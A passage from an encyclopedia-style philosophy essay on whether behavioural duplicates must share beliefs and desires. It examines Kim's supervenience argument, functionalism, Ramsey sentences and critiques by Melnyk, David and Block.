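# Must Creatures That Behave Alike Share the Same Beliefs and Desires?

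## What it means for intentional states to supervene on behaviour

Intentional states supervene on behaviour if any two creatures that would do exactly the same things in every circumstance must also believe and want the same things. Philosophers of mind have argued over this claim since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly using imaginary cases of aliens or machines that act like people but have very different insides. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim accepted the claim. Others reject it because they think belief also depends on how a creature processes information, on whether it is conscious, or on where it lives and what has happened to it.

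Beliefs, desires and intentions are intentional states, which means mental states that are about something. "Intentional" is a technical term here and doesn't mean "on purpose". A belief that the shop shuts at six is about the shop, and its content, what the believer takes to be the case, is that the shop shuts at six. Philosophers contrast such states with qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as how pain feels, how red looks or, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on zombies, what it is like to smell roasting coffee beans. A belief about coffee can be true or false, but the smell, considered just as a feeling, can't be. Whether creatures that behave alike must share beliefs may well have a different answer from whether they must share qualia. Many physicalists, who hold that the mind is wholly physical, accept that a creature could match a human being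 in behaviour and functioning and still lack qualia, but accepting this leaves open whether the creature has beliefs.

### Which behaviour counts

In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Handout 6* (2011), the MIT philosopher Alex Byrne gives his students a test case. The Newcomers are humanoid visitors who settle among humans and behave just as humans do, but their inner structure is nothing like ours. A politician asks whether they have minds at all, meaning beliefs and hopes as well as feelings. Their leader answers with a version of Shylock's speech from *The Merchant of Venice*, pointing out that Newcomers cry out when pricked and answer when asked, and asking how they could lack minds if humans have them.

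Byrne separates physical behaviour, such as an arm's rising or sounds coming out of a mouth, from agential behaviour, such as raising an arm or saying that it is time for lunch. Nobody says that it is time for lunch without meaning something by the sounds, and if a nurse lifts a patient's arm, the patient has not raised it. A creature that matches us in agential behaviour therefore has some intentional states by definition. Describing the Newcomers this way would assume what the politician doubts, and he would simply ask whether they ever really say or do anything. So the question is only interesting if "behaviour" means bodily movement and sound.

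Comparing actual behaviour is also not enough. Two people might make the same movements all their lives only because nobody ever offered either of them an oyster, which one would have eaten and the other refused. They differ in their behavioural dispositions, that is, in what they would do if they met a certain stimulus, whether or not they ever meet it. Similarly, a glass that nobody ever drops is still fragile. Behavioural duplicates are creatures alike in all actual behaviour and all behavioural dispositions, whatever is inside them. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), extends the match to the dispositions and capacities that the two would have had if their stimuli had been different, so they must also be alike in what they would learn. If a year of French lessons would leave one of them speaking French, it must leave the other speaking it with the same accent and mistakes.

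Behavioural duplication is much stricter than behaving like someone else in the ordinary sense. An actor who weeps on stage is not a behavioural duplicate of a grieving man, because the actor stops when the curtain comes down. A liar who sounds just like an honest witness would change her story for a large enough bribe, or talk differently to a friend she trusted. Everyday cases of hidden belief and faked feeling therefore don't count against the idea that behaviour fixes belief, since in all of them the two people would behave differently in some circumstances.

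Some dispositions, however, have to be left out of the comparison. Byrne points out that his fingers would twitch if someone put a probe into a certain region of his brain. If dispositions like that count as behavioural, almost any difference in wiring will be a behavioural difference, and behavioural duplicates will need to have much the same insides. But the Newcomers example was meant to suggest that insides might not matter. It is less clear exactly which dispositions to exclude. The Newcomers' leader mentions that his people eat the same food as humans, which arguably includes wine. Must a creature without human chemistry slur its words after a bottle of wine to count as a duplicate? One reasonable policy is to count only responses to what reaches a creature through its senses, which would include the taste of the wine but exclude the effects of the alcohol. As Byrne says, claims about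 behaviour and mind remain somewhat vague until someone settles what a behavioural disposition is.

### Supervenience

The claim that behaviour fixes belief is a claim about supervenience. According to Brian McLaughlin and Karen Bennett's *Supervenience* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, properties of kind A supervene on properties of kind B if and only if no two things can differ in A without differing in B. Their example is a perfect forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours as the original, because that arrangement supervenes on the molecules, but it need not be an El Greco, because that property does not. Intentional states therefore supervene on behaviour if no two creatures can differ in what they believe, want or intend without differing in what they do or would do.

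A good deal hangs on the word "can". In the 1980s Kim himself distinguished a weak and a strong form of supervenience, using the idea of a possible world, a complete way that things could have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Supervenience* has the exact wording, which for belief and behaviour comes to this:

- Weak: for any possible world w and any creatures x and y in w, if x and y are exactly alike in behaviour, they are exactly alike in their intentional states.
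- Strong: for any possible worlds w1 and w2, any creature x in w1 and any creature y in w2, if x in w1 is exactly like y in w2 in behaviour, they are exactly alike in their intentional states.

An example adapted from McLaughlin and Bennett shows that weak supervenience can hold where strong supervenience fails. Suppose Ann and Bob have each made only one assertion in their lives, that it rained in Oslo on Monday. If they live in the same world, either both have asserted a truth or neither has. In general, people in the same world who have asserted the same things must be alike in whether they have ever asserted a truth, so weak supervenience holds. But if Ann lives in a world where it rained in Oslo that Monday and Bob lives in one where it did not, they have asserted the same thing and only Ann has asserted a truth, so strong supervenience fails. The difference arises because the truth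 of their assertion depends partly on the weather, which they share within a world but not across worlds.

The weak form would be enough for the leader of the Newcomers, who lives in the same world as the humans he is talking to. If humans have beliefs and the Newcomers match them in behaviour, the Newcomers have beliefs. But it would be odd to stop there, because a defender of only the weak form allows a second world in which creatures behave in just the same way and none of them believes anything. The defender must then explain what, in place of the weather, makes the difference between the worlds. McLaughlin and Bennett demand such an explanation from anyone who accepts weak supervenience of the mental and rejects strong. Byrne states the behaviourist's thesis in the strong form, for any two possible creatures, and that is the form worth arguing about.

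A supervenience claim also depends on which possible worlds it covers. A metal's electrical and thermal conductivity vary together because of a law of physics, the Wiedemann-Franz law, and in a world with other laws they might not. Someone could likewise hold that the laws of nature rule out a mindless duplicate of a human being, while conceding that one is possible in some wider sense. The choice of worlds affects which thought experiments count against the claim. A machine too big for our universe to hold might refute a claim about all possible worlds, but it would not refute one limited to worlds with our laws.

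Supervenience on behaviour is also a weaker claim than it may sound, because it runs in only one direction. Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States Are Not*, describe some behaviourists as claiming that two organisms are in the same psychological state if and only if certain of their behaviours or dispositions match. Supervenience gives only the "if" part, that creatures alike in all their behaviour are alike in mind. Creatures that share a belief can still behave differently. Two people can both believe that the ice is thin while one stays on the bank and the other, who likes risk, goes skating. Supervenience also doesn't explain anything. Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, stresses that it is a pattern of covariation, and that the area of a circle and the length of its radius each supervene on the other although they cannot each determine the other. One can therefore accept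 that beliefs supervene on behaviour and deny that having a belief consists in behaving in certain ways. Kim needs these two positions to be compatible, because he takes beliefs to be inner states that cause behaviour.

### Behaviour, organisation and physical make-up

Belief might be fixed by functional organisation rather than by behaviour alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes the functionalist view that a mental state is defined by what causes it and what it causes, whatever it is made of. The simplest model is a machine table, a list of instructions of the form "if the machine is in state S1 and receives input I1, it goes into state S2 and produces output O1". On this model, the belief that it will rain is a state that leads to picking up an umbrella when the creature is also in the state of wanting to stay dry, rather than just a disposition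 to pick one up. Functional duplicates are creatures whose inner states and behaviour stand in the same pattern of causes and effects. The physical state that plays a functional role in a particular creature is called the realizer, and it could be neural activity in a human and something in silicon in an android.

Supervenience on behaviour is a stronger claim than supervenience on functional organisation. Suppose that beliefs supervene on behaviour, and take any two functional duplicates that start in corresponding states. They have the same machine table, so the same sequence of inputs takes them through the same series of states and produces the same movements. They are therefore behavioural duplicates and, by the supposition, share their beliefs. So if beliefs supervene on behaviour, they also supervene on functional organisation.

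The proof requires the inputs and outputs to be the same physical stimuli and movements in both creatures. The same abstract input-output table could describe both an animal that lifts a limb in response to light and a buried circuit that responds to one voltage with another. Those two share a pattern but no behaviour, so the proof doesn't show whether they share beliefs.

Supervenience on functional organisation does not imply supervenience on behaviour, because creatures can behave alike and be organised differently. Consider two pocket calculators that multiply whole numbers up to 99. One adds repeatedly and keeps a running total. The other looks up each product in a stored list, with a built-in delay so that its answers take equally long to appear. Both give the same display for every sequence of key presses, yet nothing in the second plays the role of the running total. If differences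 of that kind could ever amount to differences in belief, belief would supervene on functional organisation and not on behaviour. Since calculators presumably believe nothing, the example shows only that a functionalist is free to think such differences could matter to belief. Block thinks the corresponding difference in processing determines whether behaviour is intelligent.

Physical make-up comes last in the order. Creatures alike in every physical respect, under the same laws of nature, have inner states with the same causes and effects. Supervenience on functional organisation therefore implies supervenience on physical make-up, but not the reverse. If belief required neurons, physical duplicates would share their beliefs, while a human's functional duplicate made of silicon would have none. Even supervenience on physical make-up can be disputed, because the molecules in a head may not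 determine what a belief is about, just as the molecules in the forged El Greco do not determine who painted it.

Given this ordering, the case of the Newcomers is less decisive than it looks. Their inner structure is "nothing like ours", which could mean that they are made of different material or that the material is organised differently. If only the material is different, every functionalist will agree with the leader, and the case is no argument for supervenience on behaviour in particular. It tests the stronger claim only if the Newcomers are also organised differently from humans, and then it is less obvious what to say about them.

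### Three claims about duplicates

Sympathy for the Newcomers can lead to any of three conclusions, and people often shift from one to another. The first is that any behavioural duplicate of a human being has some intentional states. The second is that it has the same intentional states as that human. The third is only that behaving like a human is good evidence of having such states. Byrne says explicitly that the behaviourist claims more than this, namely that anything that behaves as the Newcomers do is guaranteed to have a mind.

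To refute the claim that behavioural duplicates have some intentional states, a critic needs an example of something that shows the full range of human behaviour but has no beliefs or desires. The best-known candidate is Block's machine, which converses by looking up stored replies. Byrne suggests adapting it to move as well as talk.

A case like that would also refute the claim of sameness, given that humans do have beliefs. Byrne notes that an eliminative behaviourist, who regards our everyday talk of minds as largely false, will say that neither the Newcomers nor we have minds, which is consistent with supervenience. Sameness could also fail if two duplicates both had rich mental lives but differed in one belief. Byrne's model is a creature in intense pain that behaves, and would always behave, exactly like someone who feels fine. He finds the parallel story about belief less convincing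 and leaves it to his students to say why. A likely answer is that pain has a feel, which one can imagine persisting with no outward effect. But it is hard to say what would make something a belief that the bridge is unsafe if it never affected where the creature walked or what it told its children, whatever the inducement. A critic would do better to change a belief and a desire together so that their effects on behaviour cancel out.

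Full supervenience on behaviour is broader than either of these claims about duplicates of ordinary humans, since it covers every pair of creatures that match in behaviour, including pairs that do nothing. A person with total and incurable paralysis who is still thinking has no disposition to move or speak in response to anything, and neither does a stone. They therefore match in behaviour, and by strong supervenience they must have the same beliefs. This seems to refute full supervenience, unless one counts what the person would do if the paralysis lifted. The example doesn't count against the narrower claim that any creature that behaves exactly like an active human shares that human's beliefs, and a defender of Kim would be wise to rest the case on that claim.

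To refute the claim that behaviour is evidence of intentional states, a critic has to show that, in actual circumstances, things without beliefs produce the observed behaviour fairly often. One imaginary machine is not enough, just as the mere possibility of a perfect forgery does not make a painting's look worthless as evidence of who painted it. Before sound recording, a voice in the next room saying "come in" was excellent evidence of a speaker who wanted company. It is somewhat weaker evidence now, because the voice could be a recording. A recording is far from a behavioural duplicate of a person, since it cannot answer questions. But observers see only a sample of what a thing does and have to infer its other dispositions, so they can be wrong about its mind even if its behaviour as a whole determines what it believes and wants.

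## Kim's argument that behaviour fixes belief and desire

Kim makes this argument in a few sentences of "The Causal Efficacy of Consciousness", his chapter in Velmans and Schneider's *The Blackwell Companion to Consciousness* (2007). Anderson (2012) quotes the main ones in *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem*. Kim writes that if some creatures are behaviourally indistinguishable from us, "we cannot withhold from them the capacity for intentional states". He infers that intentional states "supervene on behavior", and adds that they are "functional states specified by their job descriptions". Anderson omits some of Kim's text between these sentences, so Kim may have argued for the steps more fully than the quotation suggests.

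A job description of a state specifies what causes the state and what the state causes, but not what the state is made of.

With an unstated step filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. If creatures are behaviourally indistinguishable from us, we cannot deny them the capacity for intentional states.
2. So those creatures do have intentional states.
3. So they have the same intentional states as the humans they match, and in general intentional states supervene on behaviour.
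4. So intentional states are functional states, and a job description defines each of them.

Two years earlier, Kim had used a more cautious premise in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (Kim 2005). Andrew Melnyk's review of the book (Melnyk, *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough*) summarises it as the claim that it would be incoherent not to ascribe beliefs, desires and the like to systems indistinguishable from us in both function and behaviour. Block's look-up machine, which converses by finding stored replies, might match a person's behaviour although nothing inside it plays the roles that a person's beliefs play. Anyone who denies that the machine has beliefs has rejected the 2007 premise, but not necessarily the 2005 premise, which also requires sameness of function.

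The cautious premise also supports less, showing at most that intentional states supervene on functional organisation. Behavioural duplicates could still be organised differently and believe different things. But Kim's wider theory only requires beliefs to be functional states, so he did not need the stronger claim that behaviour alone fixes them.

### Why Kim needs beliefs to be functional states

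Kim wants beliefs and desires to cause things. He argues that nobody really acts unless a wish for coffee can make an arm move, and that nobody reasons unless old beliefs can produce new ones. Many physicalists hold that mental properties depend on physical ones but can't be reduced to them. Kim's exclusion argument, which he also calls the supervenience argument, is meant to show that on this view mental properties cause nothing.

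Suppose Maria's belief that it is raining causes her to believe that her washing is getting wet. Since the mental supervenes on the physical, some state of her brain, P\*, guarantees that she has the belief about the washing. Given P\*, she would have that belief whatever had happened beforehand. Kim concludes that the belief about the rain can only produce the belief about the washing by producing P\*, just as the only way to relieve a headache is to change the brain state it depends on. But the belief about the rain also has a physical base, P, which seems sufficient to produce P\*. So P\* appears to have two sufficient causes at the same moment, Maria's belief and P.

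Kim then uses two principles. The first, causal exclusion, is that an event with a sufficient cause at a given time has no other cause at that time, except in cases of genuine overdetermination, such as two assassins whose bullets arrive together. The second, causal closure, is that a physical event with a cause at a given time has a physical cause at that time. Exclusion requires a choice between the belief and P as the cause of P\*. If we choose the belief, closure still requires a physical cause of P\*, and exclusion then requires the same choice again. The belief is therefore excluded as a cause. Maria's earlier belief is regularly followed by her later one but doesn't influence it, just as a moving car's shadow at one moment doesn't influence its shadow at the next.

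Maria's belief does not compete with P if, on this occasion, the belief just is P. Kim thinks that a physicalist cannot give up closure, exclusion or supervenience, and so must give up the claim that the mental is irreducible. A law connecting beliefs with brain states would not be enough for him, since two things can occur together because a third causes both. He wants a reduction on which Maria's having the belief is nothing more than her being in P, and he thinks he can get one by defining the belief by its causal role.

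Melnyk rejects the exclusion principle. Drinking five whiskeys is sufficient, in the circumstances, to make him tipsy, and so is drinking a certain number of fluid ounces of alcohol. These causes are not identical, because whisky isn't pure alcohol, yet nobody would call this overdetermination. Kim could reply that the two are not separate in the relevant way, since drinking the whisky includes drinking the alcohol. Indeed a broader principle in the same book only excludes causes "wholly distinct from or independent of" one another. The trouble is that a physicalist who rejects reduction can say something very similar about Maria's belief and the brain state that realizes it. I would count this as a real weakness in Kim's motive for reduction, but

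 the argument about duplicates does not use the exclusion principle and has to be judged separately.

### Functional reduction, for a pain and for a belief

To reduce a mental property, Kim first defines it by its causes and effects, and scientists then look for the physical state that has them. On a deliberately crude definition, pain is a state that results from injury and causes wincing and groaning. In humans the state might be the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre that philosophers use as a stand-in for the real physiology. In octopuses or Martians it might be something else, so Kim expects reductions to be local, covering one species or even one individual at a time.

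Given the definition and the realizer, he can derive a fact about pain from physical facts. His example comes to this:

1. Jones's C-fibres are firing at noon.
2. In humans, injury makes C-fibres fire, and their firing produces winces and groans.
3. By definition, anyone in a state that injury produces, and that produces winces and groans, is in pain.
4. So Jones is in pain at noon.

The derivation depends on the definition in line 3. Kim treats this line as part of what "pain" means, and a proof can use definitions without counting them as premises. If the line were instead an empirical finding that pain happens to accompany states of this kind, one could ask why it does, and the derivation would have assumed a link between body and mind without explaining it. If Kim is right, there is no event of pain in Jones beyond the firing, and the pain has all the causal powers of the firing.

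A parallel derivation for a belief might go:

1. Jones is in brain state B at noon.
2. In humans, the sound of rain produces B, and in someone who wants to stay dry B makes the hand pick up an umbrella.
3. By definition, anyone in a state that the sound of rain produces, and that makes the hand pick up an umbrella in someone who wants to stay dry, believes that it is raining.
4. So at noon Jones believes that it is raining.

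This isn't yet a derivation from physical facts, because lines 2 and 3 mention what someone wants. If wanting to stay dry is then defined as the state that makes people pick up umbrellas when they believe it is raining, the definitions are circular. A fuller account of pain has the same problem. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's sample definition, pain tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body and a desire for the pain to stop.

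Functionalists avoid the circle with a Ramsey sentence, a device they take from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, which lets them define a whole group of states together. Here is a tiny theory of one belief and one desire:

*The sound of rain causes the belief that it is raining. Cold water on the skin causes the desire to stay dry. The belief and the desire together cause the hand to pick up an umbrella.*

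To get the Ramsey sentence, replace each mental term with a variable and say that something fits:

*There are states X and Y such that the sound of rain causes X, cold water on the skin causes Y, and X and Y together cause the hand to pick up an umbrella.*

The sentence contains no mental words. Jones believes that it is raining if and only if he has states X and Y that are related in this way and he is in X. He wants to stay dry if and only if he has such states and is in Y. Each definition mentions both states, but we can understand it without already knowing what a belief or a desire is. Similarly, the equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 4 each contain both unknowns, and together they fix x as 7 and y as 3.

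If brain states B and D play the roles of X and Y in Jones, and he is in B, we can now derive that he believes that it is raining. The theory is obviously false of most people, because they don't own an umbrella or are staying in. A realistic theory would have a vast number of clauses and would replace all their mental terms at once.

### Why Kim exempts qualia

Kim doesn't think this method works for qualia. Suppose tomatoes have always looked to Ines the way grass looks to Tom, and grass has always looked to her the way tomatoes look to him. Both call tomatoes red, stop at red lights and know which fruit is ripe. Tomatoes produce states in Ines and Tom that have the same job but feel different, so describing a state's job doesn't capture how it feels.

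Kim says he needs only this spectrum inversion, which is a more modest supposition than a zombie, a creature just like us but with no consciousness at all. In his textbook chapter *Consciousness and the Mind-Body Problem* he adds that inversion may not even have to be possible. If people can coherently conceive of it, words for colour experience can't be defined by behaviour and function. Still, Ines and Tom both find that tomatoes look different from grass, and they sort things accordingly. Kim holds that such similarities and differences show up in behaviour and are reducible in principle, and that only the intrinsic feel is left over.

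If conceiving of swapped colours shows that qualia have no functional definition, then conceiving of swapped beliefs, or of a creature that behaves like us but believes nothing, should show that beliefs have none either. Kim has to say that nobody can coherently conceive of these things. That is plausible for a single belief, such as a belief that a bridge is unsafe which never affects what the believer does. It is less plausible for a whole creature, and Kim's first premise is about whole creatures.

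### From "we cannot withhold" to "they have"

Kim's phrase "we cannot withhold" is about us, but his conclusion is supposed to be about the creatures. If he means that people can't help attributing beliefs to anything that behaves like a person, he is probably right, but this proves little about whether the creatures have beliefs. People also can't help seeing the two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion as unequal, even after measuring them and finding them equal.

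Kim might mean that we would have no good reason to deny that the creatures have beliefs, since we rely on behaviour when we attribute beliefs to one another. This is a better argument, but its conclusion is only that behaviour is good evidence of belief. When we rely on one another's behaviour, we also assume that we have similar brains and histories. Someone who cut open a Newcomer and found nothing familiar could no longer assume that its brain was like ours, and might reasonably become less confident that it had beliefs.

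Kim's 2005 wording allows a stronger reading, on which it is incoherent to deny that the creatures have beliefs, and then it does follow that they have them. But this premise is false if anyone can coherently describe even one duplicate without beliefs. Melnyk complains that the literature already contained such descriptions and that Kim doesn't discuss them. His examples are the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's Martian marionette, a human-looking body that a computer on Mars moves by radio, and "perhaps" Block's machine.

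The marionette's body on Earth is only part of the system that produces its behaviour, so Kim's defenders can deny that the body is the creature in question and ask whether the body and the computer together have beliefs. More generally, they can ask what a duplicate is supposed to lack. Suppose a duplicate is buying a house and lowers its offer when the surveyor says that the roof leaks, but would not have done so if the surveyor had praised the roof. Kim's defenders can ask what more it would take for the duplicate to believe that the roof leaks.

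Some opponents answer that the right sort of internal processing is missing, and others that consciousness is. Kim's short argument doesn't rebut either answer. It makes the disagreement vivid and gives opponents some reason to say what else belief requires, but it can't persuade someone who already has a view about that.

### From having beliefs to having the same beliefs

Even if the duplicates have beliefs, the first premise implies only that they have some intentional states, whereas supervenience requires them to have the same ones we do. Kim could try to show that they do by applying the premise to one belief at a time. If the house-buyer does, and would do, everything that a human who believed the roof leaked would do, it seems arbitrary to credit it with some other belief.

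The difficulty is that beliefs produce behaviour only in combination with desires, as the umbrella theory illustrates, so an interpreter who changes the beliefs can often change the desires to compensate. In *Of Mice and Madmen*, Edward Elliott raises a version of this problem for the functionalism of David Lewis, who developed the Ramsey method for mental states. Elliott argues that unless functionalists revise their account of what makes an interpretation fit, anyone can count as having any internally consistent system of beliefs, and any desires at all.

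If Elliott is right, functional definitions in Lewis's style face a serious problem, but supervenience could still be true. Suppose that behaviour leaves open which of two sets of beliefs and desires the house-buyer has. It then leaves the same two possibilities open for the matching human. The two would differ only if some further fact determined that the human had one set and the house-buyer had the other.

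Such a fact might lie outside the creature's body. This possibility bears on Kim's earlier question, in *Psychophysical Supervenience*, of whether your exact physical replica would share your psychological life. In the 2005 book, Kim finds compelling reasons to think that we can think about things in the world only because we stand, or have stood, in causal relations to them. Two creatures could have the same behavioural dispositions but have encountered different things. So Kim must either count these relations as part of behaviour, which stretches the word's meaning, or limit his claim to the aspects of belief that don't depend on them.

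### From supervenience to job descriptions

Even if beliefs supervene on behaviour, it doesn't follow that they are functional states. Kim himself points out that functionalists, emergentists and people who identify mental states with brain states all accept that the mental supervenes on the physical. Emergentists think that mental properties arise from physical ones in a way that nobody can explain. An emergentist could say that, by a brute law of nature, beliefs arise in any system that behaves as we do. Beliefs would then supervene on behaviour without being defined by their causal role.

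The claim that it is incoherent to deny beliefs to a duplicate may help Kim here. One can always coherently imagine a brute law failing, so if the denial is incoherent, a brute law can't be the reason. The obvious alternative is that the meaning of the word "belief" guarantees that the duplicate has beliefs. This is a respectable argument, but it supports a definition in terms of behaviour just as well as one in terms of inner causes. Kim wants a definition in terms of inner causes because he wants beliefs to cause behaviour.

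Definitions in terms of inner causes can also conflict with supervenience on behaviour. Consider two simple devices, each of which picks up an umbrella just when it has both detected the sound of rain and got wet since it was last switched on. In the first device, the sound of rain closes one switch, cold water closes another, and the hand moves when both are closed. The second has a single dial, which points north at the start, east after the sound alone, south after water alone and west after both. Its hand moves when the dial points west. The devices are behavioural duplicates. The switches fill the roles of X and Y in the umbrella theory, but no position of the dial fills the role of X, because the sound of rain turns the dial east if the device is dry and west if it is wet.

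Neither device believes anything, but suppose that humans resembled the first in this respect and Newcomers the second. A functionalist could say that the Newcomers would still have our beliefs and desires, because X is the state of pointing east or west and Y is the state of pointing south or west, and these either-or states satisfy the Ramsey sentence. Kim cannot easily give this answer, since he has been reluctant to treat such combinations as properties in their own right, as a passage quoted in Marian David's *Kim's Functionalism* (1997) shows. If he refuses to count them as properties, the Newcomers lack our beliefs and desires although they behave exactly as we do, and his definition of belief contradicts the claim that belief supervenes on behaviour. If he counts them, it becomes doubtful that his "inner causes" are much more than a redescription of the pattern of stimuli and movements.

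Kim can avoid the conflict by returning to his 2005 premise. Creatures that match us functionally as well as behaviourally have states that stand in the right relations, so the definition is consistent with the claim about duplicates. But he would then have to give up the claim that belief and desire supervene on behaviour alone.

Melnyk suggests that scientists could perhaps discover that beliefs are functional states, as chemists discovered that water is H2O, even if this doesn't follow from the meaning of "belief". Kim resists such discoveries about the mind. He argues that a claim of identity only redescribes what an explanation already explained, so the explanation's success doesn't support the identity. Melnyk replies that identities make a theory simpler by reducing the number of things in it, and that simplicity counts in a theory's favour. If he is right, beliefs could be functional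 states even though someone can coherently imagine a marionette without beliefs. Kim's conclusion might then be true even though his argument for it fails.

### Two objections from dualism

Interactionist dualists, who hold that a non-physical mind moves the body, can accept Kim's premise that creatures who behave exactly as we do have beliefs and desires. In their view, only a mind could produce such behaviour. The premise therefore does not support the idea that beliefs reduce to anything physical.

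This is correct as far as it goes. It also fits David's point that functionalists need not be physicalists. Functionalism defines a mental state by its causal role, and a state of an immaterial soul could in principle fill that role. Kim rules out the soul on the grounds of causal closure, since a soul that moved an arm would be a non-physical cause of a physical event. Madell (2010) in effect denies closure in *The Road to Substance Dualism*, arguing that if intentional states cause behaviour, human behaviour cannot be completely explained in physical terms.

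Kim also has an independent argument against souls, the pairing problem. When two rifles fire and two people fall, the rifles' positions determine which shot hit whom. If souls have no position, it is hard to see what makes a soul act on one body rather than another. Madell rejects this argument too. Whoever is right, their dispute is no longer about duplicates. Both sides agree that we would credit duplicates with beliefs, but Kim needs closure or the pairing problem to get from there to physicalism.

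An interactionist may agree with Kim less than it seems, though. Someone who thinks that only minds produce such behaviour is making a causal claim, and can allow that a mindless body might behave the same way in a world with different laws. The interactionist would have to rule out that possibility too in order to accept that denying that such a body has beliefs is incoherent.

A dualist can also object that the job descriptions are supposed to define mental states by physical inputs and outputs, but the inputs and outputs people actually cite are mental. For example, we naturally describe the belief that it is raining as a state that comes from seeing or hearing the rain and leads to taking precautions. Seeing is a mental state, and people take precautions on purpose. Precautions against rain also share no single kind of bodily movement, since people pick up umbrellas, close windows and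 cancel picnics.

Functionalists can reply by treating seeing and trying as further inner states, with their own variables in the Ramsey sentence, so that the only inputs and outputs left are light on the retina and movements of the limbs. The umbrella theory follows this approach, with the sound of rain as input and a moving hand as output. This removes the mental words but ties the definition to creatures with bodies like ours. On such a definition, an intelligent squid could not believe that it was raining, because it has no hand to pick up an umbrella with. The restriction causes no problem for the duplicates in Kim's argument, which match us movement for movement, but it matters a good deal if the same functional definitions are meant to cover every possible believer. Madell denies that intentional states are multiply realizable at all, and other critics of functionalism object that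 thinking is consciously directed at its object.

### States or only concepts?

David's paper raises a problem about what two different kinds of believer could have in common on Kim's view. Most functionalists think that pain is a single property, the property of being in some state that plays the role of pain, and that humans and Martians can both have it. David calls this hard-core functionalism. In the work of the 1980s and 1990s that David discusses, Kim denies that this property exists. He holds that human pain is one physical state and Martian pain is another, and that they are united only by our concept of pain, which applies to both. Kim compares pain to jade. The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and a follower of Kim would say that there are two kinds of stone and one concept.

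David thinks Kim's best argument that pain in general isn't a real property starts from causal powers. A particular carburettor has exactly the causal powers of the physical device that serves as the carburettor. Likewise, a particular pain has exactly the powers of the state that realizes it. If the realizers in different species are physically very different, their powers will be very different too, and pain in general will have no unified set of powers. David notes that to reach his conclusion, Kim must also assume that a real property has a unified set of powers. David finds the argument extremely impressive because a hard-core functionalist who is also a physicalist has trouble rejecting any part of it.

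This is awkward for belief. Humans and Newcomers with different insides would be in different physical states when they believed that it was raining. If a creature's intentional states just are those physical states, then behavioural duplicates do not share them, and intentional states don't supervene on behaviour. The concept of believing that it is raining still applies to both groups. Perhaps this is enough, since people who ask whether the Newcomers believe what we believe want to know whether the sentence "they believe that it is raining" is true, and on Kim's view it can be true of both groups. But he then has to state supervenience in terms of which concepts apply to the creatures, not which states they are in.

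In the 2005 book, Kim takes a milder position, saying that pain as a kind is causally heterogeneous but not that it fails to exist. The later textbook chapter adds that causation relates particular events, so once each particular pain has its causal powers, no further question remains about whether pain in general has any. Melnyk says he doesn't understand the remark about heterogeneity well enough to assess it.

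David also doubts that Kim can explain how the concept of pain relates to the concept of being in a state with the right causes and effects. The two can hardly be synonymous, since a child can know what "pain" means without having any idea of quantifying over properties. Two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same property, as "water" and "H2O" do, but Kim can't give that explanation here because he has denied that there is a single property for them to refer to. He might answer that two concepts can be equivalent on reflection without being synonymous. "Seven" and "the positive square root of forty-nine" differ in meaning, but anyone who understands both can work out that they pick out the same number. It is unclear whether reflection would show the same about "believes that it is raining" and a full description of that belief's causes and effects, which would be very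 long and which nobody has written.

David also worries that grasping a concept is itself mental. If grasping the concept of pain is a genuine state that different species can share, it is unclear why pain isn't one too. If grasping it is only another concept, then there is also the concept of grasping that concept, and so on without end. David suspects that a dualist will always have something left to claim. This worry seems less serious than he thinks, because each actual case of grasping a concept could be a particular brain state in a particular person, and nobody has to grasp the whole series.

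David's last objection applies to Kim and to hard-core functionalists alike. Functionalists usually build their definitions by applying Ramsey's method to a general theory, one that is true of all creatures with minds. With I for the input and O for the output, David writes the result for pain roughly like this:

*x is in pain ↔ ∃φ (x has φ, and for every organism y, I causes φ in y and φ causes O in y)*

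Here φ stands for a physical state, and the formula requires the same one to play the role of pain in every organism. If C-fibre firing plays that role in humans and something else plays it in Martians, no single state plays it in all organisms, so the formula implies that nobody is ever in pain. The mistake is like confusing "every door has a key that opens it" with "there is a key that opens every door". Functionalism became popular because it seemed to allow physically different creatures to share mental states, and this definition rules that out.

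The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker had offered a definition that avoids the problem by mentioning only the creature in question: x is in pain if and only if x has some state that does the job in x. The umbrella definition above is of this type, since it asks for states that are suitably related in Jones. David objects that, on a standard view of causation, one thing causes another only if a general law connects them, and a statement about Jones alone is not general. He proposes instead that x is in pain if and only if x belongs to some type of physical structure and has a state that does the job in every organism of that type. Humans could be one type and Martians another. He hopes this will also answer Kim's argument from causal powers, because the different structures have in common that each makes some physical state play the same role.

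Both repairs add a requirement about the creature's internal states, which matters more for the question about duplicates than the choice between them. Shoemaker's definition requires a state that plays the required causal role in x, and David's requires a structure that supplies one. A Newcomer that behaves exactly like Jones will satisfy either definition only if it has internal states with the right causes and effects, and its behaviour alone does not guarantee that it does.

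## The view that behaviour settles what a creature believes

Someone who gives up Kim's demand for inner causes can hold the simpler view that what a creature does and would do settles what it believes and wants. On this view, its insides matter only through their effects on its behaviour.

The case for this view starts from how people learn to use words like "believe". Hilary Putnam (1968), in *Brains and Behaviour*, argues against behaviourism but grants that people don't teach the word "pain" by pointing to a standard sample, as they do with "red". A teacher of the word "believes" has even less to point to. A child learns what "Grandma thinks it's going to rain" means from seeing Grandma bring in the washing and hearing her complain about the clouds, and adults keep checking their use of the word against this kind of behaviour. They can do this without knowing anything about the brain.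 Aristotle could tell what his students believed even though he thought the brain's function was to cool the blood.

A difference in belief that could never show in behaviour also seems idle, like the earlier belief about the unsafe bridge, which never affected what the believer did. Ascribing such a belief to someone wouldn't help us predict what she will do next or persuade her to do something else.

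The view also draws support from a worry about prejudice. Block, who rejects the behaviourist view, imagines Martians who write for our journals and whose films we enjoy. Psychologists from the two planets find that the mechanisms underlying the two species' behaviour are very different. For instance, one species might draw inferences directly from the sentences of its spoken language, while the other first translates them into an artificial language that makes their logical form plain. The differences look like the results of different engineering decisions. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent.

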